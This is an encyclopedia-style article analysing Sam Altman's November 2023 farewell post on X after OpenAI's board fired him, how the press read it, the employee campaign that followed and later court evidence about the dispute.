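# Sam Altman's "i loved my time at openai" post of 17 November 2023

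## The firing, the post and its first readers

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. That afternoon he posted a farewell on X, formerly Twitter. The post, his first public statement about losing the job, begins "i loved my time at openai." and contains 38 words and one emoji. Altman had the job back within five days.

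### The company and its board

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) defines artificial general intelligence as a single AI system that can match or exceed people at every economically valuable cognitive task. Because research towards such a system is expensive, in 2019 OpenAI set up a company beneath the nonprofit that could take investors' money but capped their returns at a multiple of what they put in. Microsoft became the largest investor, at about $13 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which made Altman the public face of the industry.

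Microsoft's investment did not give it a seat on the board, according to GeekWire's 2026 history of the partnership, which draws on more than 200 documents, many of them court exhibits. The nonprofit's directors kept control, and they were responsible for the mission, not for investors' profits. Altman owned no part of OpenAI, so a board vote was enough to remove him, whereas Meta cannot fire Mark Zuckerberg, as John Gruber pointed out that same Friday in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023).

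The board had six members that morning. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman (the chairman) and Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) records that three more directors had left earlier in the year: the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. After they left, Sutskever and the three outsiders were enough for a majority, which would have taken five votes on a board of nine.

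The four directors published their decision on the company's website under the title "OpenAI announces leadership transition". OpenAI (2023) stated that Altman would leave both his post and the board after a "deliberative review process". The directors had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered them in doing their job, and they no longer had confidence in him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was to stay on as an employee. The directors thanked Altman for his "many contributions" and closed by reminding readers that their responsibility was to the mission, however fast the company grew.

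The board gave no example of what Altman had been less than candid about. *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that OpenAI declined to answer when the Associated Press asked. Gruber called the board's statement scathing by the standards of corporate boards and noted that people were already guessing at a scandal.

### The order of events

All times are Pacific unless marked otherwise. The fullest account of the calls is Brockman's, which he posted on X on Friday night and which Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) reprints in full. On Thursday night Sutskever texted Altman to ask for a talk at noon on Friday. Murati learned of the planned firing that same night. At noon on Friday Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman. Sutskever told him that the board was firing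 him and that the news would go out very soon. At 12:19 Sutskever texted Brockman, and at 12:23 he sent a link to a second call, in which Brockman learned of his removal from the board.

Sources disagree about when the announcement went public. GeekWire says it went live "immediately" after the noon call. Tech Brew's *A timeline of OpenAI's roller-coaster weekend* (2023) puts it at around 12:30. Brockman wrote that it appeared at about the same time as his own call, which would put it after 12:23, and Fortune's story by Robison is timestamped 3:40 p.m. Eastern, or 12:40 in California. The later time is better supported. Brockman was working from that day's messages and gave times to the minute, while GeekWire was summarizing the afternoon in a few lines more than two years later. A gap of twenty or thirty minutes also fits Sutskever telling Altman that the news would go out soon.

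The time of the farewell post is less certain. *Sam Altman makes his first statement after getting fired from OpenAI* (Mutisi, 2023) places it less than two hours after the announcement, so before about 2:30 p.m. Pacific. The change log at the foot of The Verge's *Sam Altman fired as CEO of OpenAI* (2023) gives a firmer limit, since reporters had added Altman's post by 6:46 p.m. Eastern (3:46 p.m. Pacific). GeekWire reported that OpenAI's staff met at 2 p.m., and Altman may have posted before, during or after that meeting.

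Brockman then resigned. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal* puts this on Friday afternoon, while Gizmodo (2023) and Tech Brew put it in the evening. They can both be right, because The Verge added a post by Brockman, apparently the resignation, at 7:29 p.m. Eastern, which was 4:29 p.m. in California. The resignation clearly came after Altman's farewell post, because Brockman quoted that post when he announced he was quitting.

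At least one outlet dated the farewell post a day late. Ripples Nigeria's *Sam Altman breaks silence on OpenAI sack* (2023) dates the post to Saturday, although the copy embedded in the article is dated 17 November, a Friday. The reporter was probably working on Saturday and gave the post the date of the story. The time difference is a less likely explanation, because Nigeria is nine hours ahead of California in November, so a post from before 2:30 p.m. would have reached Lagos before 11:30 on Friday night. Abubakar's article for another Nigerian site, *Sam Altman Reacts After Removal as OpenAI CEO* (2023), is dated Friday. Reports also differ on the date of Altman's next remark, the eulogy post. Axios puts it on Friday evening, while the Associated Press report in Newsday (2023) puts it early on Saturday morning. The time difference may well explain that discrepancy, since midnight in New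 York is 9 p.m. in San Francisco.

### What Altman wrote

Altman laid the post out as a paragraph of three sentences, then a sentence standing alone, then a saluting face with nothing beside it.

Altman's first sentence, already quoted, expresses affection for his time at OpenAI, and only the past tense shows that it had ended. He did not write that he had resigned or been fired, so a reader who had not heard the news would learn only that he had left.

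He went on: "it was transformative for me personally, and hopefully the world a little bit." Altman, who had run the company behind ChatGPT, stated the effect on himself without qualification but hedged the effect on the world with "hopefully" and "a little bit". A dozen words are too few to tell whether he was being modest or dry. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was less reserved that day, writing in a tribute quoted by Robison that Altman had "changed our collective world forever".

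Altman then praised his colleagues, writing, "most of all i loved working with such talented people." "Most of all" ranks them above both the job and its effect on the world. He named nobody, so it is unclear whether he meant to include Sutskever, who was a colleague as well as a director and had delivered the news at noon. According to The Verge's sources, OpenAI's employees had learned of the firing from the public announcement, so for many of them the post was probably the first word from Altman himself.

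In the sentence that stands alone, "will have more to say about what's next later," Altman promised to talk about what came next but gave no date. He made no promise to discuss what had just happened.

The salute could be a gesture of respect, a sign-off or a joke about taking orders. Daring Fireball and Mutisi both reproduced it without explaining it.

Altman's post does not mention the board or its accusation. He neither denied the charge nor conceded anything, and he gave no reason of his own for the dismissal. Little can be inferred from this. Someone who knew the charge was fair might write such a post, but so might someone who thought it false and whose lawyer had advised waiting, or someone who did not yet know what the charge referred to. There is some evidence for the last possibility. In a statement that Brockman posted that night in both their names, and that Altman reposted, the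 two wrote that they were "still trying to figure out exactly what happened". This is their own account, given during the dispute, and Altman may still have known a good deal about the board's grievances, whose details emerged only later in interviews and court records. In the same statement they named the board and said they were "shocked and saddened" by what it had done, so Altman's public silence about the board lasted only until that night.

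### How the first readers took it

The early reports agreed that the post did not explain what had happened. *Sam Altman* (2023), from the German broadcaster DW, noted that Altman had acknowledged leaving but said nothing about his dealings with the board. Emma Roth, writing alongside Heath and Davis in *Turmoil at OpenAI*, The Verge's running news stream, observed that he "gave no details on what happened". Reporters disagreed about what Altman meant by his promise to have "more to say". Mutisi, whose summary otherwise follows Roth's almost word for word, wrote that the meaning was unclear, then suggested that Altman would share his side of the story. Digital Trends' *The world responds to the creator of ChatGPT being fired* took the promise as a hint that he might already be working on something new. Gizmodo understood it to mean that he would give details about his next steps.

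Gizmodo's reading is closest to the wording, since "what's next" refers to the future and a rebuttal of the board would have been about the past. Mutisi's reading is more a guess about motive than a reading of the sentence. It is a natural guess, though, because Altman's employer had just publicly called him less than candid, and people would expect him to respond when he said he had more to say. The Digital Trends version adds a venture that Altman had not mentioned, but it matched speculation that evening. SiliconANGLE reported that the technology journalist Kara Swisher was betting on X that he would have a new company up by Monday.

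Gruber was more interested in the lack of capitals. He observed that Altman always wrote his personal posts entirely in lowercase, and added, with an expletive, that the habit looked especially silly in a post like this one. Since this was his habit, the missing capitals are no sign of haste, distress or studied nonchalance on the day. Text messages that Altman sent to Microsoft's chief executive in January 2023, which GeekWire quotes from the court filings, are in lowercase too. Gruber's criticism is a matter of taste, but it shows that one reader that Friday found the post too casual for the occasion.

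Many people never saw the post's original style, because editors tidied it. The Verge, Abubakar and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI suddenly ousts CEO Sam Altman* all capitalized "I loved my time at OpenAI", and Abubakar added a comma after "Most of all". DW, O'Brien and SiliconANGLE kept the lowercase but ran the post together as one paragraph and dropped the salute emoji. In that form, the promise to say more later no longer stands apart from the thanks and reads more like an afterthought.

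Press reports distorted the post more by shortening it than by capitalizing it. The Verge's article stops quoting the farewell post at "a little bit", leaving out Altman's praise for colleagues and his promise to say more, and then goes straight on to the eulogy post, so its readers see him only looking back. TheWrap ended its quotation at the same point but paraphrased the promise, saying Altman would have more to say "sometime in the near future". Gizmodo's paraphrase has "soon". Both suggest a shorter wait than Altman's own word, "later". Robison kept the word "transformative" and the promise but left out the affection and the colleagues, which makes Altman seem brisker than he was.

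The last line matters most because it is the only sentence in the post about the future, and the only one over which the first reporters differed. Without it, the post would be a gracious exit by someone who has accepted the outcome. Altman does accept in public that his time at OpenAI is over, but in the last line he also tells his followers that he will have more to say.

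## The posts that followed, 17 to 22 November 2023

Altman had promised to say more about "what's next", but he did not discuss it on X for two and a half days. In the meantime he posted a thank-you to well-wishers, a joke about his shares, a message saying he loved the OpenAI team and a photograph of himself with a visitor's badge.

The best source for the times of these exchanges is Know Your Meme's *Firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, which reproduces screenshots of several posts with their timestamps. The times are evidently Eastern, because Brockman's resignation is marked 7:09 p.m. and The Verge had added it to its story by 7:29 p.m. Eastern. Altman therefore posted his farewell at 4:46 p.m. Eastern, or 1:46 p.m. in California, shortly before OpenAI's staff met at 2 p.m.

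### Friday night

Brockman published his account of the firing at 8:42 p.m. Altman reshared it with a message of his own, the eulogy post, which Zafar reproduces in full in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Wants Board To ‘Go After His Shares’*. It opens "i love you all." Altman called the day "a weird experience in many ways" and compared it to "reading your own eulogy while you're still alive". He described the outpouring of love as awesome and said the lesson was that people should tell their friends how great they think they are. By then it was close to or past midnight on the East Coast, which is why some reports date the post to Saturday.

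Business Insider's *Sam Altman kicked off a flood of ❤️ emoji posts* (2023) called the eulogy post a "god-tier humble brag". That is a little harsh, though Altman did remind everyone how much praise he had received while thanking them for it. The comparison to reading your own eulogy only works with the words "still alive", so they are weak evidence that he was hinting at a comeback.

Soon afterwards, Altman posted that OpenAI's directors "should go after me for the full value of my shares" if he started "going off". In American slang, to "go off" is to rant angrily.

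### The shares Altman did not have

Several reporters took this sentence at face value and misread it in different ways. The News Minute, an Indian news site, reported that Altman had "started spilling the beans" and that the board would go after him if he revealed its secrets. Altman had revealed nothing and had only raised a hypothetical rant. The report also changed his "should" to "will", which is the more serious error. Altman was recommending the punishment rather than predicting it, which is a strange thing to do for anyone with a fortune at stake.

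The News Minute quoted the post correctly further down, so a careful reader could have noticed the mistake. OrissaPOST, another Indian outlet, ran the same opening sentence beside a photograph credited to the news agency IANS. Both outlets probably printed the same agency story, which would mean the post was misread only once.

In *Fired Sam Altman Issues a Veiled Threat to OpenAI's Board*, published on the Kenyan site Techweez, Kombo (2023) instead saw "undefined threats" from Altman, but admitted that they were hard to decipher. Kombo also reported that Altman did not directly own any shares, which explains what he meant. Zafar took the post literally and wrote that Altman wanted the company to pursue his stock if he acted out.

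Altman had talked about his lack of shares for months. Fortune (2023) reported that at a Bloomberg conference in June 2023 he repeated that he held no stake in OpenAI and stood to gain only an "immaterial" amount through an investment by Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. He added that he had wondered about taking "just one share" so that people would stop asking. He still had no equity in September 2024, when the investor Karthee Madasamy told Fortune (2024) that this was the unusual thing about him. Startup founders normally hold a good deal of equity, because investors want them to gain or lose with the company.

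The full value of Altman's shares was zero, or close to it if one counts the Y Combinator interest. An ordinary founder who attacked the board might have had a great deal to lose, but Altman was inviting the directors to take everything he had in the company, knowing there was nothing to take. Kara Swisher, quoted in Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*, saw this at once and wondered whether he was trolling: "He has almost no shares, I believe." Business Insider judged the post "more snarky than loving" and explained, "He holds none," though Swisher's "almost" is more accurate because of the Y Combinator interest.

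Kombo was partly right. If the board had no financial hold on Altman, it could not use money to stop him from "going off", and a director who understood the joke could reasonably have taken it as a warning. But in his posts over the next three days, Altman did not attack any director or reveal any secrets.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been holding departing employees to terms very like the ones in the joke. Piper, as quoted by Willison, wrote that the exit agreement forbade them to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. Fortune (2024) quoted a former employee, Jacob Hilton, who had signed "a little over a year ago" purely to keep his equity. Daniel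 Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, said he had given up his equity to avoid being bound by the agreement. Altman confirmed that the provision existed and said OpenAI had never used it to take anything back.

Hilton's date puts the terms in force well before November 2023, so a former OpenAI employee who "went off" that autumn might have lost the full value of their shares. Altman may have been joking that the rule could not affect him, but that is an inference from the similar wording and depends on what he knew. He said in 2024 that he "did not know this was happening". Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested otherwise, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. The shares post does not show whether he knew about the terms, since the joke makes sense from someone who owned no shares, whether or not he had read an exit agreement.

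### Hearts and a visitor's badge

Altman posted "i love the openai team so much" at about 9 p.m. on Saturday, according to the timeline in Creator Economy's *OpenAI*. On Friday he had written that he "loved" working with his colleagues, and he now used the present tense because his return was under discussion. Sources had told The Verge that afternoon that the board was discussing it and had agreed in principle to resign, but a 5 p.m. deadline for a deal had passed without one.

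Murati was the first to reply, with a light blue heart. Brockman sent a red one, then reposted Murati's and added a yellow one. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, joined in with dozens of other employees, and the official ChatGPT app account posted a white heart. Business Insider, which listed these replies, could not tell what they meant. It asked whether they were a coded pressure campaign, a sign that Altman had already agreed to return, or a mass application to join his next company, and whether the colors meant anything.

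Nilay Patel wrote in The Verge's news stream that the hearts had led "everyone to assume" Altman was coming back. Alex Heath, also at The Verge, then gave a different explanation. Multiple sources had told him that employees meant to show the board who would leave to follow Altman to a new company. Their account is better evidence than an outsider's guess, but they were anonymous and could hardly speak for everyone who had posted a heart. Some people may have posted one just because they liked Altman. Murati's heart was the most awkward for the directors whatever it meant, because they had chosen her to replace Altman only the day before.

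Business Insider also noted that Sutskever had not posted a heart. Employees who would rather have stayed out of the dispute could see from such coverage that their silence might be noticed too.

On Sunday 19 November, at about 1 p.m., Altman posted a photograph of himself at OpenAI's offices with a guest badge. *Sam Altman hints at OpenAI boardroom drama in blog post* (Mollman, 2023) gives the caption as "First and last time I ever wear one of these." He could have meant that he would soon have a staff badge again or that he would never return. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported that he and Brockman were there to meet executives, including Murati, who were pressing the board to take both men back and then resign.

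At about 9 p.m. Sutskever told the staff that Altman would not return and that the directors had chosen Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive.

### From a slogan to a letter

Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced on X that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. By 12:24 a.m. on Monday, Altman had reposted the news with the words "the mission continues". This was his answer to "what's next", and it was pointed, because the directors had ended their Friday announcement by invoking their responsibility to the mission. Altman was now suggesting that he could pursue it at Microsoft without them.

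Then, shortly after 2 a.m., OpenAI employees began to post the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Know Your Meme has screenshots from four employees who posted it within 18 minutes, and Creator Economy reports that hundreds eventually did. MSPoweruser (2023) lists Murati, Lightcap, Kwon and the product executive Peter Welinder among them. Altman replied to such posts with hearts. Mollman writes that the heart became a "rallying cry" with these replies, but employees had adopted it on Saturday, and Business Insider, puzzled by the hearts, had published its article about them about twelve hours before the slogan appeared.

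The slogan was clearer than a heart. It read as a compliment to the staff, but because several hundred of them posted it at once, hours after the board had refused to reinstate Altman, it was also a reminder that they could leave. Some employees were blunter. *OpenAI employees are openly criticizing the company's leadership* (2023), an item in The Verge's stream, quotes the engineer Brydon Eastman, who wrote that everyone who had ever asked him for blind faith had been a liar and that "a chief scientist" should know this. Eastman later deleted the post.

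Sutskever, the chief scientist, changed sides at 5:15 a.m. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote, adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. Altman's whole reply, according to Quartz, was three red hearts. The other three directors still had a majority on what was now a board of four, so the decision stood, but they had lost the support of the only director who worked at OpenAI.

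Sutskever also signed the employee letter, which Swisher published on X that morning. The signatories wrote that the directors had shown themselves incapable of overseeing OpenAI and had never supplied written evidence for their allegations. They also claimed that the board had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They demanded that Altman and Brockman return, and that every current director resign after the board had appointed two new independent directors. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave for Microsoft, and would do so "imminently".

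Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, counted more than 500 signatories among about 700 employees by 7:45 a.m. By Monday evening, according to Know Your Meme, 95 percent of a staff of 770 had signed. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) put the number at 725 or more on Tuesday.

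The hearts and the slogan made it easier to sign the letter by showing employees, publicly and by name, how many of their colleagues supported Altman. By Monday, anyone nervous about signing knew that Murati and several other senior executives had already backed him. Posting a heart required no sacrifice, but a credible threat to resign depended on having somewhere else to go, which Nadella provided. The signatories said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, and Quartz thought this had helped them take such a stand. Altman meanwhile posted about the priorities he and Nadella shared, in a message beginning "satya and my" that TweakTown's *OpenAI staff threaten to follow ex-CEO Sam Altman to Microsoft* quotes.

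Many of the 95 percent who signed had reasons other than affection for Altman. The firing had endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so many signatories had a financial stake in the outcome. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* concluded in 2024 that the vast majority preferred working at a more traditional startup to working at the cautious laboratory the board had in mind. They may not have wanted to move to Microsoft either. Gwern's bibliography on Altman lists a later article by Hays and colleagues headlined "OpenAI employees really, really did not want to go work for Microsoft". A few employees held out. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* reports that the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner refused to sign.

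### Bargaining away from X

Meyer (2023) wrote on Tuesday, in *X has been indispensable in the OpenAI saga*, that the dispute had been "largely playing out" on the platform. Meyer had quit X in disgust two months earlier, which makes the concession more persuasive. The examples also support it well, since Murati's heart, the guest badge, Sutskever's regret and Nadella's job offer all appeared on X first, and at least two changed the position of people in the dispute. Sutskever's post drew almost 25 million views.

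Altman's posts that weekend left out nearly all of the bargaining. On Friday night, around the time he likened the messages of support to a eulogy, he and Brockman were planning a new company and discussing which colleagues to bring, according to a New York Times report that Oreskovic summarizes. On Saturday they were pitching it to investors. Forbes reported that some of OpenAI's existing investors wanted Microsoft to join them in threatening lawsuits and withholding the computing power OpenAI relied on. Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy write in *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go* that they saw dozens of people, including some OpenAI employees, leaving Altman's San Francisco house on Saturday evening. Some of those who posted hearts that night may have just left the house.

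The most useful statement about the board's charge came in a leaked memo. On Saturday morning Lightcap told employees that the directors had not acted in response to "malfeasance" or anything related to OpenAI's finances, safety or security, and attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Altman had posted nothing so specific. But much of the reporting on the talks relied on anonymous sources, and investors and executives who wanted Altman back had good reason to tell reporters that the board was about to give way. The Verge's Saturday report that the directors had agreed in principle to resign looked premature by Sunday night.

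Posts on X showed the strength of each side, which mattered to the negotiators because mass resignations were the main threat to the board. The negotiators settled the terms in private. By Tuesday, Meyer was calling Altman's move to Microsoft "uncertain". Late that night, when it was Wednesday 22 November on the East Coast, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive.

The employees did not get everything they had demanded. Fortune (2023) reported that Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers replaced Sutskever, Toner and McCauley on the board. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, kept his seat, while Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs. The new directors were also to oversee an independent review of what had happened. Altman had not hinted at any of these compromises on X. He set out the plan for the review in a message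 to staff, which OpenAI published on its website after his return. He used standard capitalization in the message and signed it "Love, Sam".

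## What interviews and court evidence later showed

The post looked like a goodbye on Friday, but after Altman got his job back, it could also be read as the first move in a campaign to return. Evidence on both readings comes from interviews, press reports and Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. It went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, and the exhibits include many private messages from the five days of the dispute.

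### The case for a goodbye

Altman's behavior on the noon call is the best evidence that he meant what he wrote. The New York Times interviewed more than 25 people for a report reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. According to the report, Altman joined the call from a Las Vegas hotel, where he had gone for a Formula One race. When the directors told him their decision, he asked, "How can I help?" They urged him to support an interim chief executive, and he assured them that he would. Less than two hours later he published a warm post that criticized nobody, as one would expect if he was keeping that promise.

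Only Altman and the four directors were on the call, so the story must have started with one of them. Either side could have had a motive for telling it, since it makes Altman look gracious and lets the directors say he went back on his word.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Altman said that he had been "super confused" but had accepted that the board had the power to fire him. He said he immediately began "thinking about what I was going to do next" (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*). He did not seriously consider returning until some of the directors phoned him the next morning. His words at Davos closely match "what's next" in the farewell post, and they fit the new company that he and Brockman were planning on Friday night. If he was already thinking about a start-up that afternoon, the post was both a goodbye to OpenAI and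 advance notice of a new venture.

Altman gave the same order of events under oath in 2026. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that he told the jury he had accepted the board's decision before the directors reversed course. He had a legal reason to say this by then, because Musk's side alleged that Microsoft had helped to engineer a "coup". But he had already told The Verge in November 2023, before Musk sued, that the directors had called him on Saturday morning. PC Gamer quotes his first reaction, which was defiant: "I'm hurt and angry, and I think this sucks." His story has been consistent, but it is still his own account of his motives.

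### The case for a campaign

The same New York Times report says Altman changed his mind "within hours" and "declared war" on the board. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb and an old friend, spoke to him on Friday while Altman was still in Las Vegas. Altman was toying with the idea of a start-up, and Chesky told him he should be willing to "fight back at least a little more". The investor Ron Conway also urged him to reconsider. The report says Altman then decided to take back what he felt was his, before it describes the directors' call on Saturday. If events happened in that order, Altman was wrong at Davos about when he first thought of returning.

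Altman was already angry when the directors called. In an interview with the comedian Trevor Noah, which Fortune (2023) reported that December, he recalled being unable to sleep early on Saturday morning. He wrote himself a note about what he could learn for when other people blamed him "like I'm blaming the board right now".

OpenAI employees also backed Altman very early. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in an email quoted by GeekWire that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. GeekWire places these pledges around Friday night, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, and a handful of other researchers had already quit. The email is probably the one that Internal Tech Emails dates to Sunday morning, so some of the pledges may have reached Altman on Saturday.

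By the weekend Altman was using his public support as leverage. The New York Times reported that he posted his message of love for the OpenAI team on Saturday "to capitalize on the board's vulnerability". On Sunday he discussed with Murati when to send the directors the employee letter. A suspicious reader can see the farewell post as an earlier example of the same method, because it praised the people whose loyalty he would soon need and gave his followers a reason to keep watching. The directors had acted fast and in secret because they expected him to rally his network if he found out.

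All the evidence for a campaign either dates from after the post or cannot be placed before it, which weakens this argument. Altman posted at 1:46 p.m. Pacific. That afternoon, about 15 executives told the board they would all leave unless its members resigned. This confrontation probably came after 4 p.m., because Brockman had already quit when it happened. Chesky's conversation with Altman has no published time. If Altman still needed persuading to fight when they spoke, any plan to return was not far along.

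But the timing cannot prove that Altman meant the post as a goodbye either, because he could have decided to fight within two hours of losing his job without telling anybody. GeekWire quotes no messages that Altman sent on Friday, and it warns that the exhibits it read were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. A text from Altman before 1:46 p.m. would be much better evidence than anything he did on Saturday. Without one, the post was more likely a goodbye, because the reported promise to cooperate came before it and the known pressure on the board came after it.

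### The private messages

One of the exhibits is a text that the former director Shivon Zilis sent Altman on the day of the firing, saying that she hoped he was OK and that she had "no idea what's going on". A transcription of the exhibit labels the message 6:21 p.m. UTC, which would be 10:21 a.m. in California, more than an hour and a half before the board told Altman. The label is almost certainly wrong, because Zilis was evidently responding to the news, and 6:21 p.m. in any mainland United States time zone would be after the announcement. Whatever the time, her message is not evidence of what Altman was planning.

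On Saturday at 7:42 a.m., Nadella texted Altman to ask whether he was free to talk. Altman replied that he was on a board call. "Call when done," Nadella wrote. "I have one idea." The texts support Altman's claim that the directors contacted him that morning. The New York Times also reported that D'Angelo and McCauley phoned him just before 8 a.m.

It is less clear what directors asked Altman to do. According to the report, they wanted his help to stabilize the company, which could have meant only helping an interim chief executive calm the staff. Altman told the jury that they had asked him to come back, a much larger request. A message from Sunday supports his version. When Murati told him that the directors were determined to keep him out, he asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He had little to gain by inventing this, because Murati was in contact with the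 directors and could have corrected him.

On this evidence, Microsoft had no part in any plan made before the firing. Murati warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. At 8:25 p.m. on Saturday, the day after the firing, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, saying that the company's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence. They could file the papers as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday, and Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", to which Altman replied "kk".

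Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, including the unvested equity it would have to match. He testified that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing" but better than losing them to competitors. At the trial he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes an exchange of 78 texts between Altman and Murati. Altman asked whether things were "directionally good or bad" and added that Nadella and others were anxious. "Directionally very bad," Murati answered. Altman asked to join the directors' meeting, but she told him they did not want him there. He then wrote, "i'm still willing to just walk away if that helps." Murati told him that the directors wanted a new chief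 executive in place that night, whom she called "rando twitch guy", referring to Emmett Shear.

Field puts the exchange at around 2:30 a.m. on Monday. That cannot be Pacific time, because staff had already heard about Shear at about 9 p.m. on Sunday. If the exhibit uses UTC, the exchange took place at around 6:30 p.m. on Sunday in California, when the board was still preparing to appoint Shear.

The word "still" implies that Altman had been willing to leave before, which slightly supports reading the post as a goodbye. But he made the offer during a negotiation, and in the same message he worried about "crazy lawsuits" against him. In the same exchange he asked whether it was time to send the board the employee letter. Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter". She said the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". He also asked if D'Angelo knew that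 she had rehired him, and she said yes. So Murati, the board's interim chief executive, had tried to reverse the firing while Altman was still publicly out of a job.

By Tuesday 21 November Altman was discussing with Microsoft who would sit on the next board. When he asked Nadella whether one candidate would be acceptable, Nadella answered, "No." Scott gave someone a "strong strong no". The public copy of the exchange redacts the names of people who were not chosen. Smith thought it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on Lawrence Summers, but Altman was ready to accept him. "it's bullshit but i want to save this," he wrote, and asked whether the others could live with it. There was certainly a campaign by then, and Microsoft had a say in the choice of board members.

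### What the directors had meant by candor

Altman's farewell post did not address the board's accusation, and the directors said little publicly to explain it for months. OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised them to limit what they said. When Nadella asked D'Angelo on Friday whether Altman had done anything nefarious, D'Angelo said no and spoke only in generalities.

Toner gave more detail in a podcast interview in May 2024, saying that all four directors had concluded after years of such behavior that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (quoted in Fortune). She testified by video at the trial that there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

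The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner and McCauley testified that they had no advance notice and learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called this "extremely concerning", while Toner said she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the board about the release, but he described it as a research preview of existing technology and said the directors had been discussing a chat product for months. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether this was a serious failure to inform the board.

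Other complaints concern things Altman allegedly said that were untrue, or facts he left out. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, gives three:

- Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the GPT-4 model. Toner later learned that it had approved one.
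- He did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.
- The directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman said that he did not benefit from it.

The first of these is the most damaging if accurate, because it concerns a specific statement about safety that the committee's records could confirm or disprove.

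The dispute closest to the firing concerned Toner's board seat. In October 2023 she published a paper that praised Anthropic, a rival, for delaying a product release. Altman told her the paper could cause problems for OpenAI. People with knowledge of the conversations told The New York Times that he then told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley said this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said the account "significantly differs" from Altman's recollection. Toner has said that Altman lied to push her out, and that the directors were already discussing his future at the time.

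Sutskever testified that he had spent months collecting evidence. In a 52-page memo to the board, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Field writes that, by some accounts, Murati supplied much of the material. Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related", and after the firing she quickly took Altman's side. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever changed sides too, and told the court that he had signed the employee letter to try to save the company. His reversal shows that he feared the consequences of the firing, but he may still have believed what was in the memo.

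At the trial, Altman said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed the trouble on "misunderstandings". When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him about the phrase "consistently candid", Altman said he doubted that this was the board's full reason for firing him. He also conceded that he had occasionally lied.

These accounts help to explain why Altman did not answer the charge in his farewell post. He told Chesky that Friday that he was as uncertain about the reason as everyone else, and he may well not have known which complaint was decisive. But he could probably have guessed part of the reason, because he knew about the quarrel over Toner's paper. He had phoned her about it and then emailed OpenAI's executives to say he had reprimanded her.

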